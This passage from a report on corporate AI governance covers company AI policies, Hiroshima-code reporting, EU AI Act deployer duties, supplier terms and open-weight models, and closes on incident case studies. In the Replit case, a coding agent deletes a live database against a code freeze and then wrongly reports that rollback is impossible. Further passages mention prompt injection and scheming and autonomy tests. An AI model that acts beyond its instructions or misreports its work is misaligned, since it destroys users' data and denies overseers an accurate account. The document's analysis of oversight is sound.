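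The formal standing of such texts varies too. SAP describes its policy as binding on all employees, while Telefónica calls its principles a code of conduct. At the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola, the board of directors has the power to approve policies, and the *Policy on the Responsible Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) is part of the same system of rules as the other corporate policies. Board approval makes it easier for employees to insist on a rule when a manager wants to launch quickly, though it doesn't make the rule more precise.

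### From an OECD clause to a company's sentence

Telefónica published its principles less than eight weeks after the OECD revised its own, and says its principles are "in line with" the OECD's proposals. Telefónica's main sentence on oversight is similar enough to the OECD's clause (1.2b) to compare the two part by part.

| Part | OECD, May 2024 | Telefónica, June 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
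| Force | AI actors "should implement" | "We believe" | Weakened |
| Means | "mechanisms and safeguards" | None | Lost |
| Object | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | "human oversight" | Mostly kept |
| Purpose | Addressing risks such as "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" | "to preserve human dignity and free decision-making" | Replaced |
| Qualifier | "appropriate to the context" | "appropriate to each AI use case" | Kept |

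Telefónica's sentence keeps the OECD clause's qualifier almost intact but drops the duty it qualified. The OECD clause requires companies to build something, and context determines how much. Telefónica's sentence makes the importance of oversight depend on the use case, without requiring anyone to build anything. It also drops the word "capacity", which is a smaller loss but has practical consequences. A person who reads an assistant's conversations the next morning is overseeing it in some sense, but has no capacity to stop a payment that went out overnight.

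The change of purpose has the largest effect. The OECD presents oversight partly as a defence against misuse, so a company following its clause would have to consider who might abuse the system and how a person would notice. Telefónica presents oversight as a way to protect dignity and free choice. The OECD also mentions dignity, in the preceding paragraph, but Telefónica's wording directs attention to the customer the AI is judging. A bank applying Telefónica's sentence would probably arrange human review of rejected loan applications, but it would have less reason to look for a fraudster using its assistant. The rest of Telefónica's principles don't mention misuse either.

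Telefónica's principles go back to 2018, and drafting may have been nearly complete when the OECD revised its text, so it would be unfair to conclude that the company deliberately weakened the OECD clause. The comparison shows only what a company can leave out while describing itself as aligned with a global standard.

SAP's 2022 policy words the same idea more strongly. SAP keeps the obligation by writing that "human oversight shall be introduced" where a decision by its AI may directly affect people. This condition is broader than UNESCO's for a final human decision, which covers only irreversible or life-and-death matters. A bank following SAP's rule would also have to provide human oversight when its AI rejects a loan.

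SAP left the form of oversight open, to be settled case by case. It gave three options, with definitions taken almost word for word from the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: people can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation.
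- *Human-in-command*: people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, which can include the ability to override its decisions.

For a bank's AI assistant, the choice among these forms of oversight matters more than the general duty. An employee in the loop could block each refund before it went out, while an employee on the loop might see refunds on a dashboard but be unable to stop them. Both arrangements would satisfy the 2022 wording. Only the definition of human-in-command includes overriding a decision, as one of several possibilities.

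SAP's executives have described the rule in stricter terms. FutureCIO reports that SAP's Herzig said the company's policy requires human oversight in every AI use case, including AI agents, and that people must always make the final decision. In SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, another representative, Wieczorek, said that people must always be able to "review, question, and possibly reverse" decisions made by AI. Reversal is a more realistic standard than a final human decision when an agent takes thousands of small steps an hour, but it comes too late for a payment that has already reached a criminal. In a more concrete example from SAP's training material, accountants validate the AI's matches when its confidence falls below a threshold. That rule specifies who reviews the matches and when, and would need only a record of the reviews to become a working control.

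### From a group charter to its business units

In a large group, policy wording approved at headquarters still has to reach the individual business units. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studies this at a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The paper doesn't name the company, but five of its nine authors work at the French luxury group LVMH, so the company is very probably LVMH.

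The group had issued a charter on responsible AI with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The charter applied to every unit, but each unit had to work out how to comply, and headquarters was still developing a central compliance check in 2024. Each unit had its own data infrastructure and decided which AI to build and use. The researchers interviewed data scientists, product owners, lawyers and managers and compared their answers with internal documents. They prioritized algorithms that were risky or frequently used, such as those that recommend products, forecast sales and choose audiences for advertising.

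The researchers found that LVMH's units interpreted the charter differently, had trouble turning its abstract principles into daily practice, and were inconsistent about who was accountable for overseeing risk. The company's definitions were still changing during the study. Because LVMH staff took part, the researchers had access that outsiders seldom get, but the company also helped choose which systems they examined. The assessment left out AI bought from other companies. Oversight of those systems could well be weaker, since a unit that can't agree internally on who is accountable would also have to agree with a supplier.

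Other evidence suggests that this unevenness isn't limited to one group. *Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, finds that responsible AI practices are scattered across companies. *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, which compares AI policies at news organisations and universities, finds that even organisations in the same line of work write very different rules.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose that such groups have a few shared standards and central advisers, and leave the rest of the implementation to each unit. A requirement to name the person who can switch off each AI system would work well as one of those standards. A hotel and a fashion house would name different people, but headquarters could check both with the same question.

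## Company reports under the G7 Hiroshima code

Company AI policies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own topics. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct comes with a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The G7 did not write the code for companies that only use AI, but they can answer the same questions as OpenAI or Google.

### The code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and their digital ministers adopted its two main texts that December. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as a set of guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The second is a code of conduct, which gives developers more detailed, voluntary guidance in 11 actions. Only the principles therefore apply to a bank that buys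 an AI customer assistant.

In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, and it accepted reports from deployers as well as developers. It still seems to have had developers mainly in mind, since its analysis of the first 20 reports is the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD matched each section to numbered actions in the code, so the questions are a good guide to what a company must explain to show that it follows the code:

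- **Misuse.** Companies explain how they identify and address misuse throughout a system's life.
- **AI security.** A five-part question covers cyber risks, access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the handling of vulnerabilities, the frequency of reviews and threats from insiders.
- **Monitoring after release.** Companies explain how they deal with incidents, vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use, and whether they keep records of incidents.
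- **Loss of control.** No question covers it. A company could bring it up when defining "unreasonable risks", but the OECD did not ask whether anyone can override or stop a system. It did not ask about human oversight either.

The last gap is surprising, because the OECD had added the ability to override AI systems to its own principles nine months earlier.

### Who reported in the first round

The OECD required participants to answer every question and report again each year. It checked that a company was eligible, had answered everything and had provided working links, but did not assess whether the answers were true.

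Nineteen reports had appeared by the end of April 2025 and 24 by late November. The Indian technology company Infosys added a 25th on 29 December. Five of the first 24 came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five had taken part in the safety testing session at Bletchley and can reasonably be classed as frontier developers, though Amazon is the most debatable case.

The other 19 organisations are non-frontier, though some build smaller models. Nine are Japanese, including Hitachi, Fujitsu and SoftBank. The United States, Canada and Germany have two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea have one each. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom took part, although all three belong to the G7.

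Most of the 19 sell technology. One exception is Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. No bank, insurer or hospital reported. According to Bogen and colleagues, six of the 24 organisations wrote mainly as deployers, eight as developers and the rest from a mixed or other perspective. The first round therefore contains little about companies that buy AI and use it in another line of business.

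### One frontier developer and three other companies

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) can be compared with reports of the same title by NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, and TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT and customer services company. A third non-frontier participant, the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, has fewer than ten employees. Bogen and colleagues found that the consultancy used its report to describe how it advises clients, so its answers are more about recommendations than controls on its own AI.

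| Concern | OpenAI | NTT | TELUS Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Specific: classifiers, rules and manual analysis to detect abuse | Partly specific: bought filters; monitoring of logs only planned | Generic: regular assessments for "misuse potential" |
| AI security | Specific: an outside firm simulates attacks on its systems | Partly specific: limits on users and on documents the AI can search | Specific on general IT, generic on AI |
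| Loss of control | Specific: tests of model autonomy, with thresholds for safeguards | Absent | Generic: monitoring for "unexpected behaviors" |

**OpenAI** gives details an outsider could check. Before it released GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make the model misbehave. The company bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and has disrupted covert influence operations that tried to use its models.

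On loss of control, OpenAI describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a tracked risk category needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI also reports that two outside groups tested its o1 model. Apollo tested it for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and METR tested how well it could work autonomously. Model developers, product teams and risk reviewers are among those who review OpenAI's test results, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its answer on this point who makes the final decision.

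**NTT** mostly reports on systems that combine an existing language model with a search of the customer's documents. To guard against misuse and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), it evaluates filters sold by other companies and adds those that work. It seeks outside testing for language models that the general public uses, while its own staff check systems built for a single organisation.

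NTT is unusually open about what it has not yet done. It "plans" a help desk for each project to receive reports of malfunctions, and it "intends" to monitor what users enter and what the AI answers. If a bank's customer assistant issued a series of wrong refunds, a help desk like this would hear about them, but NTT's report does not specify who could then switch the assistant off.

**TELUS Digital**'s report is 43 pages long, compared with NTT's 12, but most of its answers on identifying and testing for risks describe ordinary IT security. It lists ten kinds of software test, including security tests for cross-site scripting, a long-known attack on websites, but does not list prompt injection. In response to a question about systemic risks, the company mentions corruption checks on business partners and its relationships with outside lawyers. In places it writes that it "appears to have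 a comprehensive approach", as if someone had inferred the answer from general security documents.

TELUS Digital reports that it keeps an inventory of every tool that involves AI, and that a governance team assesses each one against the risk categories of the EU AI Act. Very few of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's dataset disclose a registry of AI models. TELUS Digital's six-stage procedure for security incidents includes "containment", which could mean disconnecting a faulty AI system, though the company does not specify this in the report.

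Bogen and colleagues report that TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" on the grounds that it does not deploy advanced AI systems. That is hard to reconcile with the OECD's definition, which covers almost any system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. A company with enough AI tools to need an inventory probably has some that qualify. TELUS Digital may have taken "advanced" to mean "frontier", an easy mistake with a code addressed to developers. A bank could skip the same questions for the same reason.

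Comparing the deployers with OpenAI is partly fair. NTT has little reason to run autonomy tests on a model that another company trained, but it does have reason to explain how staff can stop a system it has connected to a customer's records. The OECD's questions did not prompt it to give that explanation.

### High-level answers that outsiders can't verify

Bogen and colleagues, mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Most organisations, unlike NTT, did not clearly separate practices already in place from planned ones. Many described tests of their AI but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, to show whether the tests worked.

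The reports also differ in scope. Thirteen describe company-wide practices, ten combine these with details of particular models, and one focuses on models. A customer comparing two suppliers might find that one report covers general governance and the other a specific product. The reports run from 9 to 60 pages, but length does not indicate quality. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at ten pages, less than a quarter as long as TELUS Digital's.

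Telecommunications and IT services companies tended to fit AI into their existing risk management, with ethics committees, security rules and legal review, and to engage little with problems specific to AI. Some frontier developers relied heavily on links to their own published documents and were vague about how their policies work in practice. A company can change a linked page later, so readers may be unable to tell what it had committed to when it reported.

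The review attributes some of this to the questionnaire. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could answer by confirming that they had a policy. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations, how staff escalate problems and whether anyone independent has audited the answers. These questions would bring the reports closer to documenting working controls.

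Companies may resist reports that are easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues cite University of Tokyo researchers' interviews with 11 participating organisations, which objected to a proposal to rank or score reports. A ranking would favour companies with strong controls over those with weak controls, which are better off if readers can't tell the two apart.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It replaces many of the open questions with checklists, usually followed by space for an explanation. Deployers use the same form as developers. Companies state whether they are model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination, and symbols beside each question show which roles should answer it.

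The division of roles makes sense for questions about training data, but less so for others. For example, the OECD does not specifically recommend that deployers say whether outsiders can report incidents to them. The bank's customers would often be the first to notice the assistant misbehaving, so the bank needs a way to receive reports as much as its supplier does.

The new questions on AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, come closest to covering the missing topic of loss of control. Companies that develop or deploy agents indicate whether they limit what an agent may do, log its actions, monitor it, and have "human oversight or interruptibility mechanisms". Another checkbox covers the ability to interrupt a series of actions or withdraw an agent's authority. A company can also tick "Not currently implemented", which would distinguish companies that lack a control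 from those that don't mention it.

A company that ticks a box has only mentioned a commitment. The OECD asks who has the authority to put an AI system into use and what approvals that person needs, but when it asks about interrupting agents, it does not ask who may do so or how often anyone tests the mechanism. The bank could therefore name the executive who approved its assistant without saying who can stop it.

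**Wider risks.** The first questionnaire asked how companies work with others on systemic risks. Version 2.0 describes these as risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" and asks which outside groups a company works with, and whether it does so continuously or only when needed. It also adds a checkbox for risks from interactions among several AI agents, with a follow-up question on how the company monitors them. Large companies almost never mention this risk, so the addition could change what companies disclose.

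Under several security headings, companies can tick a box saying they have delegated these responsibilities by contract to their model or infrastructure provider. That is an honest answer about protecting model weights if a bank never holds them, but the option also appears under access controls, where it is a poor answer for the bank's own access keys. The OECD also asks for a written description of the main security measures, which gives readers some chance of noticing when the delegation answer doesn't fit.

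Saeri and colleagues recommend stating which safeguard addresses which risk, but companies still do not have to do so. The OECD asks how a company classifies risks and, separately, what practices it follows at each stage of a system's life. The bank could enter "human review" under "Operate and monitor" without saying whether staff review refunds, loan decisions or the assistant's tone.

### Reports since the revision

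The OECD's list showed 35 new reports at the end of November 2026, 31 of them published on 2 October. Sixteen appear to come from first-round participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and NTT. One American entry has no name and is probably Google's. The other 19 reports come from new participants. TELUS Digital is not on the list, although its parent company TELUS is.

The new reports come from a somewhat wider group. France went from no reports to ten, more than any other country, after the OECD launched the revision in Paris during the French G7 presidency. One of the ten is from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris and is a clearer example of a deployer than almost any first-round participant. There are still no reports from Italy, the United Kingdom, or any country in Africa or Latin America.

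Many companies that promised a report have yet to publish one. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 when it was launched. At least 20 of those that the OECD (2026) named in its launch announcement had reports on the list by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando had also pledged but had none there. The OECD set no deadline for the pledges, only a cut-off of 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, so some of the missing reports may still appear.

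## What law and model suppliers require of deployers

The EU AI Act is the framework companies name most often when asked which AI standards they follow, and unlike reporting under the Hiroshima code, complying with it is mandatory. Article 26 lists the duties of deployers, but only for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for.

### Article 26, step by step

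Suppose the bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision, the bank must do the following:

1. **Follow the instructions.** The bank takes technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system as its provider instructs.
2. **Assign overseers.** It gives the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
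3. **Check the inputs.** Where the bank controls the data that go into the system, it makes sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
4. **Monitor.** Staff watch how the system operates and, where relevant, inform the provider.
5. **Suspend use.** If the bank has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it stops using it. It also informs the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the regulator responsible, without undue delay.
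6. **Report serious incidents.** The bank immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
7. **Keep logs.** It keeps the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them.

The bank must also tell loan applicants that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

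These duties come much closer to a working control than anything in the OECD or UNESCO principles. They require a record and overseers with real authority, and they set some deadlines. But the bank doesn't have to test whether it can suspend the system quickly, and the Act doesn't specify which employee decides whether to suspend it.

The Act also makes an exception for banks, whose monitoring duty counts as fulfilled if they comply with EU financial rules on internal governance. This spares banks duplicate work, but general governance rules may not require anyone to watch a particular AI system. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the exception also covers the duty to suspend a dangerous system, which is in the same subparagraph.

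Even if companies complied fully with the EU AI Act, the public would learn little. Saeri and colleagues point out that the Act requires notices to individuals and technical documents for regulators, but no reporting on the AI risks that companies face or create. Certain deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the market surveillance authority (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

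### Which uses count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For most private companies, the listed uses most likely to apply are filtering job applications and evaluating staff.

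For banks and insurers, the main entries are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* with practical examples. Its web page *Essential Services* gives these among others:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
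| Helping a customer complete a credit application | No |
| Handling complaints about a loan decision | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Watching existing loans for early signs of default | No, if solely for internal prudential purposes |
| Assessing a life insurance applicant's risk | Yes |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | No |

Annex III also exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

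The bank's customer assistant appears to fall outside Annex III, even if it can issue refunds, because the list classifies systems by the kind of decision they support and has no entry for software that can move money on its own. Article 26 would therefore require trained overseers for a loan-scoring tool that only makes recommendations, but not for an assistant that can move money without approval. The OECD's clause on overriding AI systems covers both, but it isn't binding.

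Some lighter duties do cover the assistant. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to providers and deployers of certain systems (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). These rules are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. Companies must also support their staff's AI literacy, but the EU weakened this duty in 2026. The Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. It now requires only supportive measures and states that companies need not guarantee any specific level.

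### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even if it did not train the underlying model. The bank that connects a bought model to its account records and adds its logo is therefore probably the provider of the assistant, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model.

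This makes little difference for the assistant but a large one for a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's role if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank's staff started using a general assistant to score loan applicants, the bank could become responsible for the system's design and documentation as well as its use.

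A bank in that position would need information that only its suppliers have. Article 25 requires the original provider to co-operate with the new one, and requires component suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give. The 2026 amendments made breaches of these duties punishable by fines, which partly addresses the gap in supply-chain accountability that Golpayegani and colleagues identified.

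### The 2026 deferral

Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Deployers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those whose high-risk AI is part of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028.

The EU's two main reasons were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

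The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the new dates. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The EU dates a system from the first sale of its type and model, so if a supplier first sells a loan-scoring system in November 2027, a bank could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Replacing the language model inside such a system might well count as a significant change, so the exemption should help older statistical tools more than products that suppliers update every few months. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems have not changed.

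### Duties on frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models already have binding duties under the Act. These duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely through the companies and products that rely on the model. They have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before most deployers must follow Article 26.

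Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) summarises four extra duties. Developers must evaluate their models, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also monitor, report and address serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

| Concern | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Deployer of a high-risk system | Main responsibility |
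|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | No separate duty among the four | Assign competent people with authority | Deployer, using measures the system's provider indicates |
| Loss of control | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Suspend use and report | Both |
| Misuse | Test the model against attack, reduce risks from its use | Follow the instructions for use | Developer |
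| AI security | Protect the model | No separate duty in Article 26 | Developer |

Despite the last row, banks must still attend to security, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets security rules for their IT in general, including IT they buy. But a deployer in a less regulated industry could comply with Article 26 without considering instructions hidden in a customer's message, unless the provider's instructions for use mention them.

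The Digital Omnibus shows how the EU divides responsibility for misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Providers break the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards. Deployers break it only if they use a system for that purpose. A company that buys an image generator and uses it for advertising does not break the ban, even if poor safeguards mean the generator would produce abusive images on request.

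Developers also have more detailed guidance on how to divide responsibility. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply, calls for developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must describe this division in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Article 26 has an equivalent for the overseer, but none for assurance, which means having someone else check that the oversight works.

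The EU also divides supervision between its AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. Deployers outside that group answer to national authorities. In November 2026 the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. A national authority investigating the bank's assistant may need the same kind of information about its underlying model, but has no direct authority over the model's developer.

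### What the OECD asks of companies that buy AI

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) isn't binding, but it covers many uses that Article 26 leaves out. Due diligence here means finding the harm that a company's activities or business relationships might cause and preventing or reducing it. The OECD divides companies into suppliers of inputs such as data (Group 1), companies that take part in an AI system's lifecycle, for example by developing it (Group 2), and users of AI systems (Group 3). A bank that builds its own assistant on a bought model may belong to both Groups 2 and 3.

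A company in Group 3 starts by listing all its uses of AI, from recruitment to customer service, and deciding which need closer study. Low-risk uses may need nothing more. The company then identifies the businesses that developed those systems. If it finds a high-risk supplier, it should ask that supplier directly:

- which standards it has committed to follow
- which serious risks it has found, and how it chose which to address first
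- what it has done or plans to do about them, if possible with dates
- how it measures the results
- how it helps to repair any harm.

When a supplier won't answer in enough detail, the OECD suggests that buyers consult academic studies, safety ratings or reports from non-governmental organisations while continuing to press the supplier. This is realistic advice for a small company with little influence over a frontier developer.

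The guidance also fills a gap in the OECD's principles, whose clause on overriding AI systems doesn't specify who must provide the means. For companies in all three groups, the OECD now suggests contingency plans for AI failures, processes for decommissioning systems safely, and ways to monitor and respond to incidents. It also recommends that senior managers oversee due diligence and that companies document who is responsible for managing risks. A bank that took all these steps would have most of what it needs for a working control, but the OECD presents them as practical examples and says that not all of them will suit every company.

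How much a company must do about a harm depends on its role in causing it. A company that causes harm should stop it and repair the damage. A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence over the others involved. If harm is only "directly linked" to a company through a supplier, the company should press the supplier to act.

Suppose a flaw in the bought model makes the bank's assistant reveal one customer's balance to another. The bank has probably contributed to the harm, rather than only being linked to it, because it decided which records the assistant could read. The OECD adds that a link can become a contribution over time if a company keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing about the problem. A bank that learns of the flaw and renews the contract unchanged therefore has a weaker case for saying it was only linked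 to the harm than one that didn't know.

### Suppliers' usage policies

A company that buys access to a model hosted on the supplier's computers must also accept the supplier's terms. These terms apply whether or not the Act classes a use as high-risk, and they took effect long before Article 26 will. Suppliers revise them often, but the 2025 versions show how the suppliers' approaches differ.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 set rules for consumer-facing uses in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance, including loan approvals. A qualified professional had to review the AI's advice or decision before it became final, and the customer had to disclose that it was using AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 covered a longer list of areas, including credit, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions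 in them without human review. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that sells access to models from several developers, gave its customers more discretion. Its policy required those making "consequential decisions" with AI to evaluate the risks and adopt suitable human oversight, testing and other safeguards.

Of the three rules, Anthropic's was the most precise about who reviews and when. It would have covered some financial advice that Annex III leaves out. None of the three would have required a person to approve each routine refund by the bank's assistant, unless the refund counted as a high-stakes or consequential decision.

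All three suppliers prohibited fraud and attacks on computer systems. They also made customers responsible for activity under their accounts, so the bank had to protect its access keys. If a thief used a stolen key, the bank would have to explain the unusual traffic, although the supplier might notice it.

Suppliers can enforce some of these rules better than others. They can scan requests for signs of fraud and suspend an account, but they can't see whether a loan officer read the AI's recommendation before rejecting an applicant, because that happens inside the bank. Enforcing the rule on human review therefore depends on the deployer's honesty or on a complaint from someone affected. Suspension can also penalize people who did nothing wrong. If the supplier cut off the bank's assistant because one fraudster had misused it, the bank's other customers would lose the service too.

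### Running a downloaded model

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the bank runs such an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't read the requests, detect misuse or withdraw access. The licence may still ban certain uses, but the developer would seldom learn of a breach. If a cloud company hosts the model for the bank instead, that company can still monitor or suspend the service.

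This arrangement makes some safety tasks easier. Customer records can stay on the bank's servers, a supplier can't update the model overnight, and the bank can shut the model down without anyone's help. Other tasks become entirely the bank's responsibility, including detecting misuse, filtering harmful output and replacing a model that has a serious flaw. A large bank may have the staff for this, but a small retailer probably doesn't.

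EU law only partly reflects this shift. The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A bank that scores loan applicants with a downloaded model must therefore still follow the high-risk rules. But it may have less information about the model, because developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the requirement to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models.

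Many companies also adapt a downloaded model by training it further on their own data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this doesn't automatically make them the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that if a company's changes are too small to create a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must ensure that the modified version complies. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, so a company could remove a safeguard without anyone having a clear duty to document the change.

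Reporting an incident may also be harder. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider first, but the developer of a downloaded model may have no contract with the deployer and no office in Europe. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the Act's rules for providers on reporting serious incidents apply to the deployer, with the necessary changes.

In the United States, the debate is about where these models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring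 the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

The report also gives reasons to use the Chinese models: they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. A company that runs one on its own servers needn't send any data to China or depend on a single American supplier that could raise prices or suspend its account. The remaining security concern is that the model might contain a hidden weakness that the company's tests would miss.

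An American open-weight model would reduce concern about Chinese influence over its training, but no supplier could detect a fraudster misusing either model on the bank's own servers. The chairs' warning about removal also applies to American models, since a company that has built its products around any one model may need a long time to replace it. The OECD's advice to plan for decommissioning is therefore most useful before a company chooses a model.

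## Incidents that tested companies outside the frontier laboratories

Three incidents at companies that do not train frontier models offer some evidence of whether such companies' controls would work in an emergency, which neither a law nor a supplier's terms can establish. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a customer's live database. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In October 2026, thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used one of its internal AI tools during the attack.

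### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building an app with Replit's agent for nine days when the agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

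These instructions called for a person to review every change, but they existed only in the conversation, and the agent evidently still had the access it needed to delete live data. Human oversight therefore depended on the model following the instructions. A bank would have the same weakness if it told its customer assistant not to issue refunds without asking, but left it connected to the payment system.

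Lemkin discovered the deletion and posted about it on 18 July. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his public reply with "We saw Jason's post", which suggests that the company learned of the deletion from its customer. By then it was too late to stop the agent, so the outcome depended on whether anyone could recover the data.

The agent's output made recovery less likely because it described a rollback, which restores an earlier version, as impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported the same day that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while in the interview with Masad, the recovery is credited to Replit. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback function, as his post suggests.

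A customer who trusted the agent's account might have given up on data that still existed. People who oversee an agent therefore need a way to check the state of a system without relying on what the agent reports. The same caution applies to the agent's explanation of the deletion. It generated text saying that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated, but a model's later account of an error isn't a record of what caused it.

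The main concern here is human oversight, with a small element of loss of control, because the agent acted against its user's instructions. Replit's published material seems to have covered how to repair damage but not how to prevent it. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says a rollback reverses changes by "AI-powered features" as well as "any database changes". That safeguard worked, but the passage describes restoring the "development environment", where programmers try things out, and the agent had been able to reach the production database, which held the live data.

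Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review. Replit also started to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. The separation is the most important change because it works even when the model doesn't follow an instruction. Replit began introducing it over a weekend, so it could probably have done so before the incident.

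### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

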